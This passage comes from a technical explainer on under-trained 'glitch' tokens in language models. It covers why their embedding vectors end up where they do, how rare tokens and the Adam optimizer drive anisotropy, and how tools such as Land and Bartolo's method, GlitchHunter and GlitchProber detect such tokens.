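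Pythia and GPT-NeoX are in between. Their code applies weight decay only to weights that the model used in the current step, so the row of an absent token does not shrink. At the rates above, if a token appears in 100 of 100,000 steps, decay shortens its vector by only 0.3%. As expected, Land and Bartolo found that the norms of under-trained tokens in these models are low but not zero. The norm still predicts which tokens are under-trained, probably because the vectors start short and training lengthens those of common tokens.

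All three results match the derivation, but the comparison is not controlled, because OLMo v1 and v1.7 differ in more than weight decay. Land and Bartolo know of no systematic test in recent models that changes only this setting. Such a test would also be useful because they suspect the setting affects how well a model can learn rare tokens, which is plausible given the loss of 95% between appearances.

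### Tied embeddings and GPT-2

With tied embeddings, an unused token's row gets no gradient from the input side, but it gets one from the output side at every prediction. The vector that the model's first layer receives for that token has therefore been trained only to keep the token from being predicted.

The output side has the stronger influence even for ordinary tokens. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied OLMo model with an untied one, after fitting a linear map to align their embedding spaces. The tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output embeddings and 0.53 with its input embeddings. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, the figures were 0.64 and 0.51. The two OLMo models used different versions of the training data, which could account for some of the mismatch, but that difference would not obviously favour either side, and the GPT-Neo and Pythia pair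 shows the same pattern.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, used this asymmetry to explain the odd vectors that Rumbelow and Watkins found in GPT-2, whose embeddings are tied. He counted 99 tokens in its vocabulary that never appear in OpenWebText, and others that rarely do. These tokens get a strong training signal as outputs, where the correct prediction is always something else, and none as inputs. Training pushes their vectors to where they produce very negative logits, and any strange behaviour when GPT-2 reads them is a side effect.

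GPT-2 effectively adds a constant to each token's logit, though it doesn't store these constants as separate parameters. Just before the model computes the logits, a step called layer normalization rescales the hidden state and adds a learned vector to it. The dot product of that vector with a token's output embedding is the token's constant, which is the same in every prompt. For instance, if the learned vector is (1, 0), a token with the output embedding (−3, 0) always has 3 subtracted from its logit.

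Nanda described two easy ways for training to keep a token's logit low. It can give the token a short vector and a very negative constant, or a long vector that points away from some direction in which the hidden state always has a large component. In his plot, the constants mostly followed token frequency. Some of the rarest tokens had very short vectors and very negative constants, while others had long vectors and less negative constants.

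McCormick (2025) reports the same pattern in GPT-2. The most positive constants belong to words such as "the" and "and", and the most negative belong to many word fragments and to rare tokens such as "RandomRedditor" and "SolidGoldMagikarp". McCormick learned of the effect from Nanda's code, so this is not independent evidence. GPT-2 may still be able to use these tokens, since Land and Bartolo did not confirm " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in that model.

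The distances that Rumbelow and Watkins published fit part of this account. In GPT2-small, the tokens nearest the centroid include " externalToEVA", " TheNitrome" and several control characters, which Land and Bartolo also found to be untrained in GPT-2. They are all between 1.530 and 1.538 from the centroid, while the average token is 3.39 away. In GPT2-xl, tokens of the same kind are the farthest from the centroid, at distances of 3.320 to 3.340, compared with an average of 1.84. " TheNitrome" is in both groups, at 1.536 in the small model and 3.324 in the large one.

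A shared push would explain why the rare tokens in each model are at nearly the same distance, but not why that distance is unusually short in one model and unusually long in the other. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the vectors stayed close to their starting values and that the two models started differently. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation for a tied model, where every prediction pushes on these vectors. Nanda's two types may also explain the difference, if short vectors dominate in one model and long ones in the other, but this is still a guess.

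### Why GPT-J's rare tokens sit at the centroid

Nanda expected GPT-2's clusters not to carry over to GPT-3, because someone who had worked on GPT-3 told him its embeddings were untied. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's vectors, so nobody outside the company can check this directly. GPT-J is the obvious substitute because it has GPT-2's vocabulary and untied embeddings. Its rare tokens are even closer to the centroid than those of GPT2-small. Rumbelow and Watkins list " attRot", "EStreamFrame" and others at distances of 0.062 to 0.064, about as close as " SolidGoldMagikarp".

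These vectors are not short, however. *Mapping the semantic void*, a post about GPT-J's embedding space, reports that the centroid is 1.718 from the origin and that all tokens, including those closest to the centroid, have norms between 1.74 and 2.24.

Neither weight decay nor a lack of updates could produce this result. Weight decay would have moved the vectors towards zero, but the centroid is about 1.7 away from zero. A vector that kept its random starting value would be far from the centroid, because GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, and in that many dimensions two unrelated random directions are almost always close to a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, an untouched vector with a norm of 1.74 would be about √(1.718² + 1.74²) = 2.45 from the centroid, rather than the observed 0.06.

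The likely explanation is a detail of the code. Xiao, in *Should gpt-j-6B model's embedding layer have bias?*, noticed that GPT-J's original software implements the input embedding as a linear layer, which by default includes a bias, a learned vector that the layer adds to its output. The widely used Hugging Face version has an ordinary lookup table with no bias. An early prototype by GPT-J's developer, kingoflolz (2021), in *jax-sharded-transformer*, contains the same kind of linear layer. With this design, the input vector of token *i* is

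*e<sub>i</sub>* = *w<sub>i</sub>* + *b*

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the token's own row and *b* is the shared bias. Training updates *b* at every step, because every token in every prompt uses it, but it updates *w<sub>i</sub>* only when token *i* appears. If a rare token's own row is almost empty, its input vector is almost exactly *b*. The rows of ordinary tokens point in many different directions and largely cancel out in the average, so the centroid is also close to *b*. Anyone converting the model to a plain lookup table can preserve its behaviour by adding *b* to every row, and the published vectors look as if this happened.

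The other measurements are consistent with this. The average distance from the centroid is about 1.0. If an ordinary token's own row has that norm and is at right angles to a shared offset of 1.718, the total norm should be √(1.718² + 1.0²) = 1.99. *Mapping the semantic void* reports an average of about 2.

*Mapping the semantic void* describes the tokens as lying where two hollow shells intersect, one centred on the origin and the other on the centroid. A reader pointed out in the comments that a single random cloud centred away from the origin would look the same in high dimensions. Another asked why the cloud would not be centred on the origin, and the bias gives a reason.

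The distances can't show why the rare tokens' own rows are so small. The rows may have started small and stayed that way, or weight decay may have shrunk them.

In OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama, the vectors nearest the centroid are almost certainly very close to zero. According to the data sheet *OpenLLaMa-3b*, the centroid of the 3-billion-parameter version has a norm of 0.1847, and the ten tokens nearest to it are between 0.1849 and 0.1853 away. A vector of exactly zero would be 0.1847 away. These tokens look like ordinary characters, such as "O", "Z" and "!", but they are the single-byte duplicates that the tokenizer never uses. This is clear from their token numbers, which are three higher than their byte values because three special tokens come first. "O" is byte 79 and token 82, "Z" is byte 90 and token 93, and "!" is byte 33 and token 36.

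In both GPT-J and OpenLLaMA, the tokens closest to the centroid are rare or unused. In OpenLLaMA this is because the centroid happens to be near zero, and in GPT-J it is because the rare tokens share an offset with all the other tokens.

*Mapping the semantic void* also tried to infer GPT-3's geometry indirectly. Asked to define artificial vectors near the centroid, GPT-J typically answered "a person who is not a member of a group". GPT-3 defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" and gave similar answers for several other glitch tokens. The post takes this as a hint that these tokens are also at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid. The evidence is weak because GPT-J gives definitions about group membership at almost every distance, including the distance where ordinary tokens lie.

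### When a short vector means a rare token

The table lists what affects the input vector of a token that never appears in training, and where researchers found the vectors of rare tokens.

| Model | Tied | What acts on an unused input vector | Where rare tokens' input vectors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo v1.7 | No | Weight decay at every step | Near zero |
| OLMo v1 | No | Nothing | Not near zero |
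| Pythia, GPT-NeoX | No | Nothing, since decay skips unused rows | Short, but not near zero |
| GPT-J | No | A shared bias, probably | About 0.06 from the centroid, with norms of at least 1.74 |
| GPT2-small | Yes | The push on output embeddings | Closer to the centroid than other tokens |
| GPT2-xl | Yes | The push on output embeddings | Farther from the centroid than other tokens |

Rare tokens thus tend to have small norms only in the input embeddings of untied models, and only if weight decay acts on unused rows long enough to shrink them or the vectors start out shorter than those of common tokens are after training. If the embedding layer adds a shared bias, one must subtract it before comparing norms. In GPT-J, subtracting the centroid has nearly the same effect, and the rare tokens then have the shortest vectors.

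Even where the rule holds, it applies to tokens that were missing from the training data, not to every token that looks like junk. Some junk tokens in gpt-oss, for example, have unusually high norms.

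## How rare tokens shift the whole embedding space

At every prediction, training pushes the output vector of an unused token away from the hidden state. It does the same to most other tokens in a large vocabulary at nearly every prediction, because they are rarely the correct token. Several researchers therefore blame rare tokens for anisotropy, a distortion of the whole embedding space in which vectors point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around zero.

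Experiments on tied embeddings largely support this, but only when the optimizer scales each token's updates separately, as Adam does. Anisotropy also occurs in hidden states, where rare tokens account for less of it. Removing anisotropy from the embeddings improved performance in some experiments but not others.

### Measuring anisotropy

The simplest measure is the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, this average is close to zero if the vectors point in random directions.

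Another measure, the isotropy score, starts from a sum over all token vectors *w<sub>i</sub>* for a direction *a* (a vector of length 1):

*Z*(*a*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(*w<sub>i</sub>* · *a*)

If the vectors spread evenly, *Z* is about the same in every direction. The score is the smallest *Z* along the main axes of the set of vectors, divided by the largest. It is 1 when the vectors are perfectly isotropic and near 0 when they are very anisotropic.

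A third measure is the norm of the centroid divided by the average norm of the vectors. The table shows all three measures for the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), before and after adding (3, 0) to each.

| Vectors | Average cosine similarity | Isotropy score | Centroid norm ÷ average norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted by (3, 0) | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Shifted, then doubled in length | 0.93 | 0.0025 | 0.97 |

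The shift makes the vectors look almost identical by cosine similarity, although the distances between them have not changed. Doubling the length of every vector keeps the angles the same but lowers the isotropy score twentyfold, so the score is hard to compare between models whose vectors differ in length.

### A theorem about unused words

In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer English-German translation model with tied embeddings. Almost every pair of its token vectors had a positive cosine similarity, and the vectors formed a narrow cone in a two-dimensional projection. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method for learning word embeddings, spread out around zero instead.

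To explain the cone, they started with a word that never appears in the training data. Suppose training has finished for everything except this word's vector *w*. Over *M* predictions with hidden states *h<sub>i</sub>*, the part of the problem that still depends on *w* is to minimize

(1/*M*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log(exp(*h<sub>i</sub>* · *w*) + *C<sub>i</sub>*)

where *C<sub>i</sub>* is the contribution of all other words to the softmax sum. Lowering any of the dot products lowers the loss. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as *w* moves along it, and the best *w* is infinitely far away.

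Such a direction exists exactly when no weighted average of the hidden states equals zero. If the hidden states are (2, 1) and (2, −1), the direction (−1, 0) has a dot product of −2 with both. If (−5, 0) is also a hidden state, a weighted average of the three can equal zero, so no such direction exists.

Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization makes the condition almost certain to hold. Layer normalization shifts and rescales a hidden state so that its entries sum to zero, then multiplies each entry by a learned number *g<sub>k</sub>* and adds a learned number *b<sub>k</sub>*. Dividing each resulting entry by *g<sub>k</sub>* and adding up the results always gives Σ *b<sub>k</sub>*/*g<sub>k</sub>*. Every hidden state therefore has the same dot product with the vector (1/*g*<sub>1</sub>, 1/*g*<sub>2</sub>, …). Unless that dot product is zero, this vector or its opposite is a direction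 the theorem requires.

Moving a token's vector along this direction lowers its logit by the same amount in every prompt. Nanda found the same kind of constant in GPT-2. This part of the proof does not apply to the Llama models, because their normalization does not subtract the mean or add a vector.

A second theorem extends the result to words that do occur, but rarely. Let ε be the share of sentences that contain the word. The theorem compares the best vector for the whole training set, *w*<sub>ε</sub>, with the best vector for only the sentences without the word, *w*<sub>0</sub>:

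‖*w*<sub>ε</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>‖² ≤ 4ε*B* / (α − ε(α + β))

Here α is the minimum curvature of the loss on sentences without the word, β limits how far the loss on sentences with the word can curve downwards, and *B* limits the size of that second loss. The bound holds if ε is less than α/(α + β). If all three constants are 1 and the word appears in 1% of sentences, the two vectors are at most 0.2 apart. Two rare words are missing from nearly the same sentences, so their best vectors should be close to each other.

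Both theorems assume that only one vector changes, but in real training the hidden states and all the other vectors change too. The theorems also don't show that rare words affect common ones. In this account, the embedding space becomes anisotropic because most words are rare enough for the push to dominate, and even "is" makes up only about 1% of the training text.

### A narrow cone or a shifted cloud

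Gao and colleagues thought the cone limited what the model could express. Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) described the same geometry as vectors that have drifted together in one direction. A round cloud of points looks like a cone from far enough outside it. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) recounts that Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the average vector makes the embeddings almost perfectly isotropic. Biś and colleagues attributed the drift to repeated updates that push rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction.

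If the anisotropy is only a shift shared by all the embeddings, it is less serious than the word "cone" suggests. In an untied model, such a shift leaves every probability unchanged, so it cannot limit what the trained model predicts. In a tied model, it also adds a constant vector to every input to the first layer, which could matter.

The remedy that Gao and colleagues proposed fits the shifted-cloud description too. They added a penalty to the loss based on the cosine similarities between all pairs of the *N* token vectors. If *ŵ<sub>i</sub>* is token *i*'s vector rescaled to length 1, these similarities add up to

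Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> *ŵ<sub>i</sub>* · *ŵ<sub>j</sub>* = ‖Σ<sub>i</sub> *ŵ<sub>i</sub>*‖² − *N*

The penalty is therefore large only when the vectors share a direction. Adding it raised the English-German model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, from 27.30 to 28.38. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions, even with the penalty.

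### Freezing the rare tokens

Yu and colleagues tested whether rare tokens affect the rest of the vocabulary. They divided their six-layer model's vocabulary into the most frequent 30% of tokens, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%. Early in training, the rare group separated from the others, which then began to degenerate as well.

That order could be a coincidence, so they trained the model again with the rare tokens' vectors frozen at their random starting values. The next table compares the two models.

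| Tokens | Isotropy score, normal training | Isotropy score, rare tokens frozen | Perplexity, normal training | Perplexity, rare tokens frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.426 | 0.840 | 16.58 | 16.48 |
| Middle | 0.286 | 0.651 | 224.24 | 233.92 |
| Rare | 0.198 | 0.831 | 813.76 | 3,017.53 |
| All | 0.293 | 0.739 | 20.77 | 20.78 |

The frozen tokens' high score means little, since random starting vectors are already isotropic. The important result is that the frequent tokens' score nearly doubled, even though they were still trained normally.

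In further runs, Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare tokens partway through training. Each time, the rare tokens' isotropy dropped sharply. The frequent tokens' isotropy then fell too, and the two groups became more similar. This is good evidence that training the rare vectors causes the wider distortion, although each result comes from a single run of a small model.

Softmax may explain the effect on frequent tokens. At the start of training, the rarest 20% of tokens have about 20% of the probability. As their logits fall, the other tokens' probabilities rise. When this raises a token's probability above its frequency in the text, as it sometimes does, training pushes that token away from the hidden states too.

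In their gradient-blocking experiment, isotropy followed the same pattern as perplexity. Blocking the push from other rare tokens raised the overall isotropy score only from the normal 0.293 to 0.317, so nearly all of the distortion came from predictions where the correct token was not rare.

### Gradient gating

Yu and colleagues used this result to design a training method, adaptive gradient gating. It counts how often each token appeared in the previous *K* training steps, where *K* is the number of steps in one pass through the data. In their main language-modelling test, a token was classed as rare if it had appeared fewer than 0.03 times per step on average.

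When the correct token is a common one, the method multiplies the push on each rare token by that token's average number of appearances per step. A token that appeared 100 times in 10,000 steps gets 1% of the usual push, while a token just above the threshold gets the full push. A second gate weakens the push that the rarest tokens receive from other rare tokens. The method leaves the pull towards hidden states where the rare token is correct at full strength.

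A token that never appears gets no push from either gate, so its vector should stay near its starting value, apart from any weight decay, and not drift in the direction that untrained tokens share in ordinary models.

In a model with GPT-2 medium's architecture, trained on Wikipedia articles, gating raised the isotropy score from 0.377 to 0.813. Without the first gate, the score was only 0.367. Perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75, again partly as a direct result of the weaker push. Perplexity on frequent tokens rose from 13.30 to 13.35. Since rare tokens make up so little of the text, the two changes cancelled out, and overall perplexity stayed at 15.51.

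Gating made the vectors reflect word meaning better. The five nearest neighbours of "policymakers" changed from "Steam", "death", "Venezuel", "includ" and "reason" under normal training to "politicians", "environmentalists", "activists", "planners" and "economists". The model also predicted 345 different rare tokens on the test text, compared with 91 under normal training and 300 in the human-written original.

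### Why the optimizer matters

Yu and colleagues trained all their models with Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk argue that without it, rare tokens could not have shifted the embeddings as a whole. The reason is that, for any correct token *c*, the gradients on the output embeddings cancel:

Σ<sub>i</sub> (*p<sub>i</sub>* − 1[*i* = *c*]) *h* = (Σ<sub>i</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* − 1) *h* = 0

because the probabilities sum to one. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so the updates also sum to zero. Individual vectors can move a long way, but their average stays where it started. This is still true with momentum, a common addition that averages each gradient with earlier ones.

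Adam breaks the balance by dividing each update by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this average in three models and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam therefore enlarges its updates about 100 times more than the other token's, compared with plain gradient descent.

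In the earlier three-token example, plain gradient descent moved the correct token by (0.1, 0.05) and each of the others by (−0.05, −0.025). If one of the others is rare and Adam makes its move 10 times larger, it moves by (−0.5, −0.25). The average of the three vectors then shifts by (−0.15, −0.075), directly away from the hidden state (2, 1).

Their alternative, Coupled Adam, replaces the separate running averages with one average for the whole vocabulary. All tokens then have the same effective learning rate, and the updates again sum to zero. The researchers compared it with standard Adam and with gradient descent with momentum, changing the optimizer only for the embeddings. They trained models with tied embeddings and 125 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

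| Optimizer for the embeddings | Isotropy score | Centroid norm ÷ average norm | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 0.10 | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.83 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

All three models had the same vocabulary and training data, and therefore the same rare tokens, but only standard Adam produced a large shift. Rare tokens alone are therefore not enough to cause the problem. The freezing experiment shows that Adam alone is not enough either, because most of the anisotropy disappeared when Adam no longer updated the rare tokens. The best-supported explanation is that the softmax loss pushes rare tokens away from the hidden states, and Adam magnifies that push more than it magnifies the opposite movement of common tokens.

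The shift also grows with training. When the 125-million-parameter model was trained with standard Adam, its isotropy score fell from 0.31 after 5 billion tokens to 0.21 after 10 billion and 0.10 after 20 billion.

Coupled Adam doesn't completely remove the shift in larger models. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, the centroid's norm was 14% of the average embedding norm, compared with 41% under standard Adam. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tied embeddings cause the remaining shift, because the gradients that reach the shared matrix from the input side don't have to sum to zero. They did not train an untied model to check.

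Switching from standard Adam to Coupled Adam also reversed the relationship between a token's frequency and the length of its vector. With standard Adam, the correlation was between −0.41 and −0.66 in every experiment, so frequent tokens tended to have shorter vectors. With Coupled Adam, it was between 0.69 and 0.87. None of these models was trained with weight decay on the embeddings. A short vector in a tied model can therefore belong to a common token or a rare one, depending on how the model was trained.

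### Anisotropy without rare tokens

Godey and colleagues studied hidden states instead of embeddings. If rare tokens were the only cause of anisotropy, models that read and write characters or bytes should have much less of it. They ran several such models on Wikipedia text and calculated the average cosine similarity between hidden states in each layer. All of the models were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Those that work only with characters or bytes, such as Google's ByT5, seemed even more anisotropic than those that predict words or word pieces.

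This doesn't rule out rare tokens completely, because a byte vocabulary also has entries that UTF-8 never uses. But Godey and colleagues also found anisotropy in speech models, which take in sound instead of text. The average similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer of the three they tested. Several image models built on transformers, the architecture behind language models, were anisotropic too, but one called MiT was not. Most image models built on convolutions, an older design, were isotropic.

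The researchers therefore suspect self-attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. For each position, the model computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of every position it can use. A softmax turns these dot products into weights, which determine how much each position contributes. Attention is sharp when a few positions get most of the weight.

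In one test, they added the same random vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer layer. The outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were, and attention became sharper as the added vector grew. They then examined checkpoints from the training of BERT, an early language model. In nearly every attention head, the average query and the average key gradually came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper overall.

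Godey and colleagues conclude that anisotropy may help the model form sharp attention patterns, though they acknowledge that they show correlations and have not proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Alignment between the average query and the average key cannot sharpen attention alone, because their dot product adds the same amount to every score and the softmax cancels it out. The keys also have to differ from one another along the shared direction.

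Their findings are compatible with those on rare tokens because the two sets of findings concern different vectors. Rare tokens and Adam explain the shift in output embeddings and in tied embeddings. Self-attention is a plausible cause of anisotropy in hidden states, especially in models without a token vocabulary. The two effects may also be connected, because unused tokens drift away from the average hidden state. If the final hidden states were centred on zero, most of the pushes on these tokens would cancel and Adam would have little drift to magnify.

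The input embeddings of an untied model need a separate explanation because tokens outside the prompt get no gradient there. In GPT-J, the centroid's norm is about 86% of the average norm, higher than in any model Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained. The probable cause is the shared bias in GPT-J's embedding layer, which is unrelated to rare tokens.

### Whether isotropy improves performance

The next table compares isotropy and perplexity with and without each change to training. The perplexities for Coupled Adam are calculated from the published losses. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the models and test data differ between rows.

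| Change to training | Model | Isotropy score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens frozen | 6 layers | 0.29 → 0.74 | 20.77 → 20.78 |
| Gradient gating | GPT-2 medium design | 0.38 → 0.81 | 15.51 → 15.51 |
| Coupled Adam | 760 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.28 → 0.94 | 14.6 → 14.2 |
| Coupled Adam | 2.6 billion parameters, 52 billion tokens | 0.51 → 0.86 | 9.55 → 9.71 |
| Coupled Adam | 2.6 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 0.34 → 0.65 | 8.42 → 8.41 |

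Isotropy rose greatly in every case, but overall perplexity hardly changed in three of the five and got worse in one. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk conclude that Coupled Adam helps when there is enough training data. Their smaller experiments, each repeated three times, support this because the advantage grew with the amount of data. The evidence for the 2.6-billion-parameter model is much weaker, because they trained each version only once and the improvement with 210 billion tokens was 0.002 in loss and 0.2 percentage points in average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

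Translation models benefited more. With gradient gating, Yu and colleagues reached BLEU scores of 28.70 with a small translation model and 29.81 with a larger one, compared with 27.30 and 28.40 for the original versions. Both scores were slightly better than those with the cosine penalty. But these models are small by current standards, and the gain could come from better learning of rare words or from more isotropic embeddings, since gating affects both.

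The largest improvements are on word-similarity tests, which compare the cosine similarity of two words' vectors with human ratings. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam raised the average correlation from 0.05 to 0.57. A shift distorts cosine similarity. In the four-vector example, it changed the similarity of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from −1 to 1. The higher correlation therefore shows that the vectors are easier to compare by angle, which matters to anyone who uses nearest neighbours to study a model, but these tests don't measure how well the model predicts text.

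## Detecting under-trained tokens

The surest way to find under-trained tokens is to count how often each token appears in the training data, but few developers publish that data. Researchers therefore look for signs of rarity in the model's weights or in its answers. Checking the weights takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model. The model has to run at least once per token to check its answers, and a vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens or more.

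Land and Bartolo combine the two approaches by using the weights to pick out suspicious tokens and then prompting the model with only those. Other tools report far more glitch tokens, largely because they test for something different.

### Checking the tokenizer first

Land and Bartolo start by tokenizing each token's own text to find the unreachable ones. They exclude these and tokens that hold only part of a character from the later steps, because they can't automatically build text prompts for either kind.

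These exclusions lower the final counts. For example, Command R's 306 confirmed tokens do not include its 1,400 unreachable emoji, which all appear untrained based on their weights. In some models, unused control markers raise the count because the tokenizer accepts them as ordinary text, so they stay in the test.

### Ranking tokens by length or direction

In models with untied embeddings, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the norm of the input embedding *e<sub>i</sub>*:

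‖*e<sub>i</sub>*‖ = √(Σ<sub>k</sub> *e<sub>ik</sub>*²)

Tokens with the shortest embedding vectors are the most likely to be under-trained, because the vector of a token that never appears in the training data either shrinks under weight decay or keeps its initial length, which is usually short.

In tied models, a rare token's vector can be short or long, so they use its direction instead. They first choose a set *R* of tokens that the model almost certainly never saw. These can be reserved placeholders, byte values that UTF-8 never uses, or spare rows in the matrix that belong to no token. The average of their output embeddings is

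*u*<sub>ref</sub> = (1/|*R*|) Σ<sub>i∈R</sub> *u<sub>i</sub>*

and each token's score is its cosine distance from that average:

*d<sub>i</sub>* = 1 − (*u<sub>i</sub>* · *u*<sub>ref</sub>) / (‖*u<sub>i</sub>*‖ ‖*u*<sub>ref</sub>‖)

A small distance means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

Suppose two reserved placeholders have the output embeddings (−1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), so *u*<sub>ref</sub> = (−1, 0). A token with the output embedding (−0.8, 0.6) has a dot product of 0.8 with *u*<sub>ref</sub>. Both vectors have norm 1, so the distance is 0.2. The table ranks four tokens in an invented untied model, where both indicators are available.

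| Token | Output embedding | Distance from *u*<sub>ref</sub> | Input norm | Highest probability when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Magikarp" | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| " taxp" | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.30 | 12% |
| " policy" | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.90 | not tested |
| " the" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.95 | not tested |

Both indicators rank " Magikarp" first and " taxp" second. When we prompt the model with these two tokens, only " Magikarp" has an output probability below Land and Bartolo's 1% threshold. If the model used tied embeddings, the input vector of " Magikarp" would also be (−0.8, 0.6). Its norm would be 1, the same as for " the", so we could detect it only by its direction.

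Ranking tokens by vector norm works as long as under-trained tokens have smaller norms than ordinary ones, even if those norms are far from zero. This probably explains why the ranking worked for GPT-J, although a shared bias appears to keep all of that model's vectors long. An ordinary token's vector also includes the token's own row, which makes it longer still, so rare tokens come first when the vectors are sorted from shortest to longest.

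Land and Bartolo also tried more elaborate versions of the direction indicator, because the rows of Gemma's matrix are very similar. Subtracting the average row raised the number of confirmed tokens in Gemma 2B from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the main shared direction lowered it to 2,889. The choice made little difference in most other models, so they kept the simple version.

They expected the input norm to be the more sensitive indicator for untied models, but it found fewer tokens than cosine distance in the two such models where they compared the indicators (53 against 63 in Mistral 7B, and 175 against 177 in OLMo v1.7). The input norm's practical advantage is that nobody has to choose the reference set *R* by hand.

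### Prompting the model with the candidates

A ranking has no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of the eligible tokens. They use three prompts that make an ordinary token very easy to produce:

- The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows it doing so about 20 times with the candidate token.
- The second asks an assistant what the token means, after an example in which the assistant begins its answer by quoting the phrase.
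- The third contains the token several times in a row and describes it as a phrase that repeats indefinitely.

The model generates three tokens after each prompt, at temperature 0. Land and Bartolo record the candidate's probability at each step and take the highest of the nine values. If that value is below 1%, they count the token as confirmed.

This is a strict test. A model might give the correct token a probability of 5% and always write something else, yet the token would not count as under-trained. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some of the tokens they reject can cause errors in ordinary use.

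The test can also flag a well-trained token. Some models are so biased toward English that they translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. Others have learned a token only as input, as with Jamba's start-of-text marker. In these cases, the weights are a more reliable sign of under-training than the prompt results.

In most models, between 5% and 50% of the candidates fail the test, which corresponds to the usual estimate that 0.1–1% of the vocabulary is under-trained. This estimate depends partly on the procedure, which tests only 2% of the tokens and so cannot confirm more than that. Qwen1.5 32B came close to the limit, at 1.6%, while Jamba had only 6 confirmed tokens, or about 0.01%.

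### Comparing the ranking with training data

Land and Bartolo used the open model OLMo v1.7 to check their indicators against the number of times each token appeared in the first pass through the training data. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts. The relationship held for common tokens as well as rare ones, across ten orders of magnitude.

They then ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens instead of just the top 2%, and confirmed 191. The 993 tokens with the shortest input vectors included 175 of them. Testing 2% of the vocabulary therefore found 92% of the tokens that a full search would confirm. Among the remaining 48,582 tokens, only 16 failed, or about one in 3,000. (The figure of 178 in Land and Bartolo's main results for this model matches one of the direction indicators, not the norm.)

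This is strong evidence for the ranking, but OLMo v1.7 is a favourable case because weight decay left the vectors of its untrained tokens close to zero. The norm did not work for OLMo v1. The 2% cut-off is reasonable only for models with few under-trained tokens, and it would miss a much larger share of them in a model like Qwen1.5.

All the models they tested use BPE. They expect results could be quite different for Unigram, a way of building vocabularies that, unlike BPE, does not leave intermediate fragments behind.

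### Clusters, activations and uncertainty

Other researchers looked for every token that a model mishandles, whatever the cause. Testing the whole vocabulary is the simplest method, but it took Li and colleagues about six hours per model on average. Their faster tool, GlitchHunter, relies on their observation that glitch tokens lie close together in the embedding space.

GlitchHunter links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and gives closer pairs stronger links. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, then divides the tokens into many small clusters. The tool tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster and discards clusters in which it finds no glitch token. It rebuilds the network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until it has no more clusters to discard, then returns the remaining tokens.

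Li and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported tokens that are glitch tokens, and recall, the share of all glitch tokens that the tool reports. Across eight models, the tool averaged 99.44% precision and 63.20% recall, and took about a fifth of the time of a full search. Picking the cluster nearest the centre of the embedding space, as the early work on GPT-J might suggest, achieved only 30% precision and 24% recall.

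Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found much lower recall when they tested GlitchHunter on five models in *GlitchProber*. It averaged 26.52%, and was between 10% and 15% for the two models with vocabularies above 150,000 tokens. Part of the difference is that the two groups defined glitch tokens differently. In Llama-2-7b-chat, GlitchHunter found more glitch tokens in the second study (1,955) than in the first (1,494 on average). Its recall still fell from 65% to 30%, because Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in that model, whereas Li and colleagues' figures imply about 2,300.

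Zhang and colleagues' own tool, also called GlitchProber, examines the model's internal activity as it reads a token. They ask the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary and label each one as normal or glitch. For these tokens, they also record the attention weights and the activity of the feed-forward networks, the parts of the layers that process each position separately. In Llama 2 they use layers 19 to 28 of 32, because normal and glitch tokens differ more in the later layers.

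They then compress these measurements to 75 numbers per token and train a support vector machine classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier needs only one pass through the model for each remaining token, while a full repetition test requires generating about 20 tokens.

Finally, GlitchProber asks the model to repeat every token the classifier flags, and drops those the model repeats correctly. Zhang and colleagues define a glitch token as one the model fails to repeat, so this check guarantees 100% precision. The average recall of 64.47% is more informative. The tool took 89 minutes per model on average, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter and 1,610 for a full search. Labelling 70% of Llama 2's vocabulary instead of 10% raised recall only from 69% to 78%.

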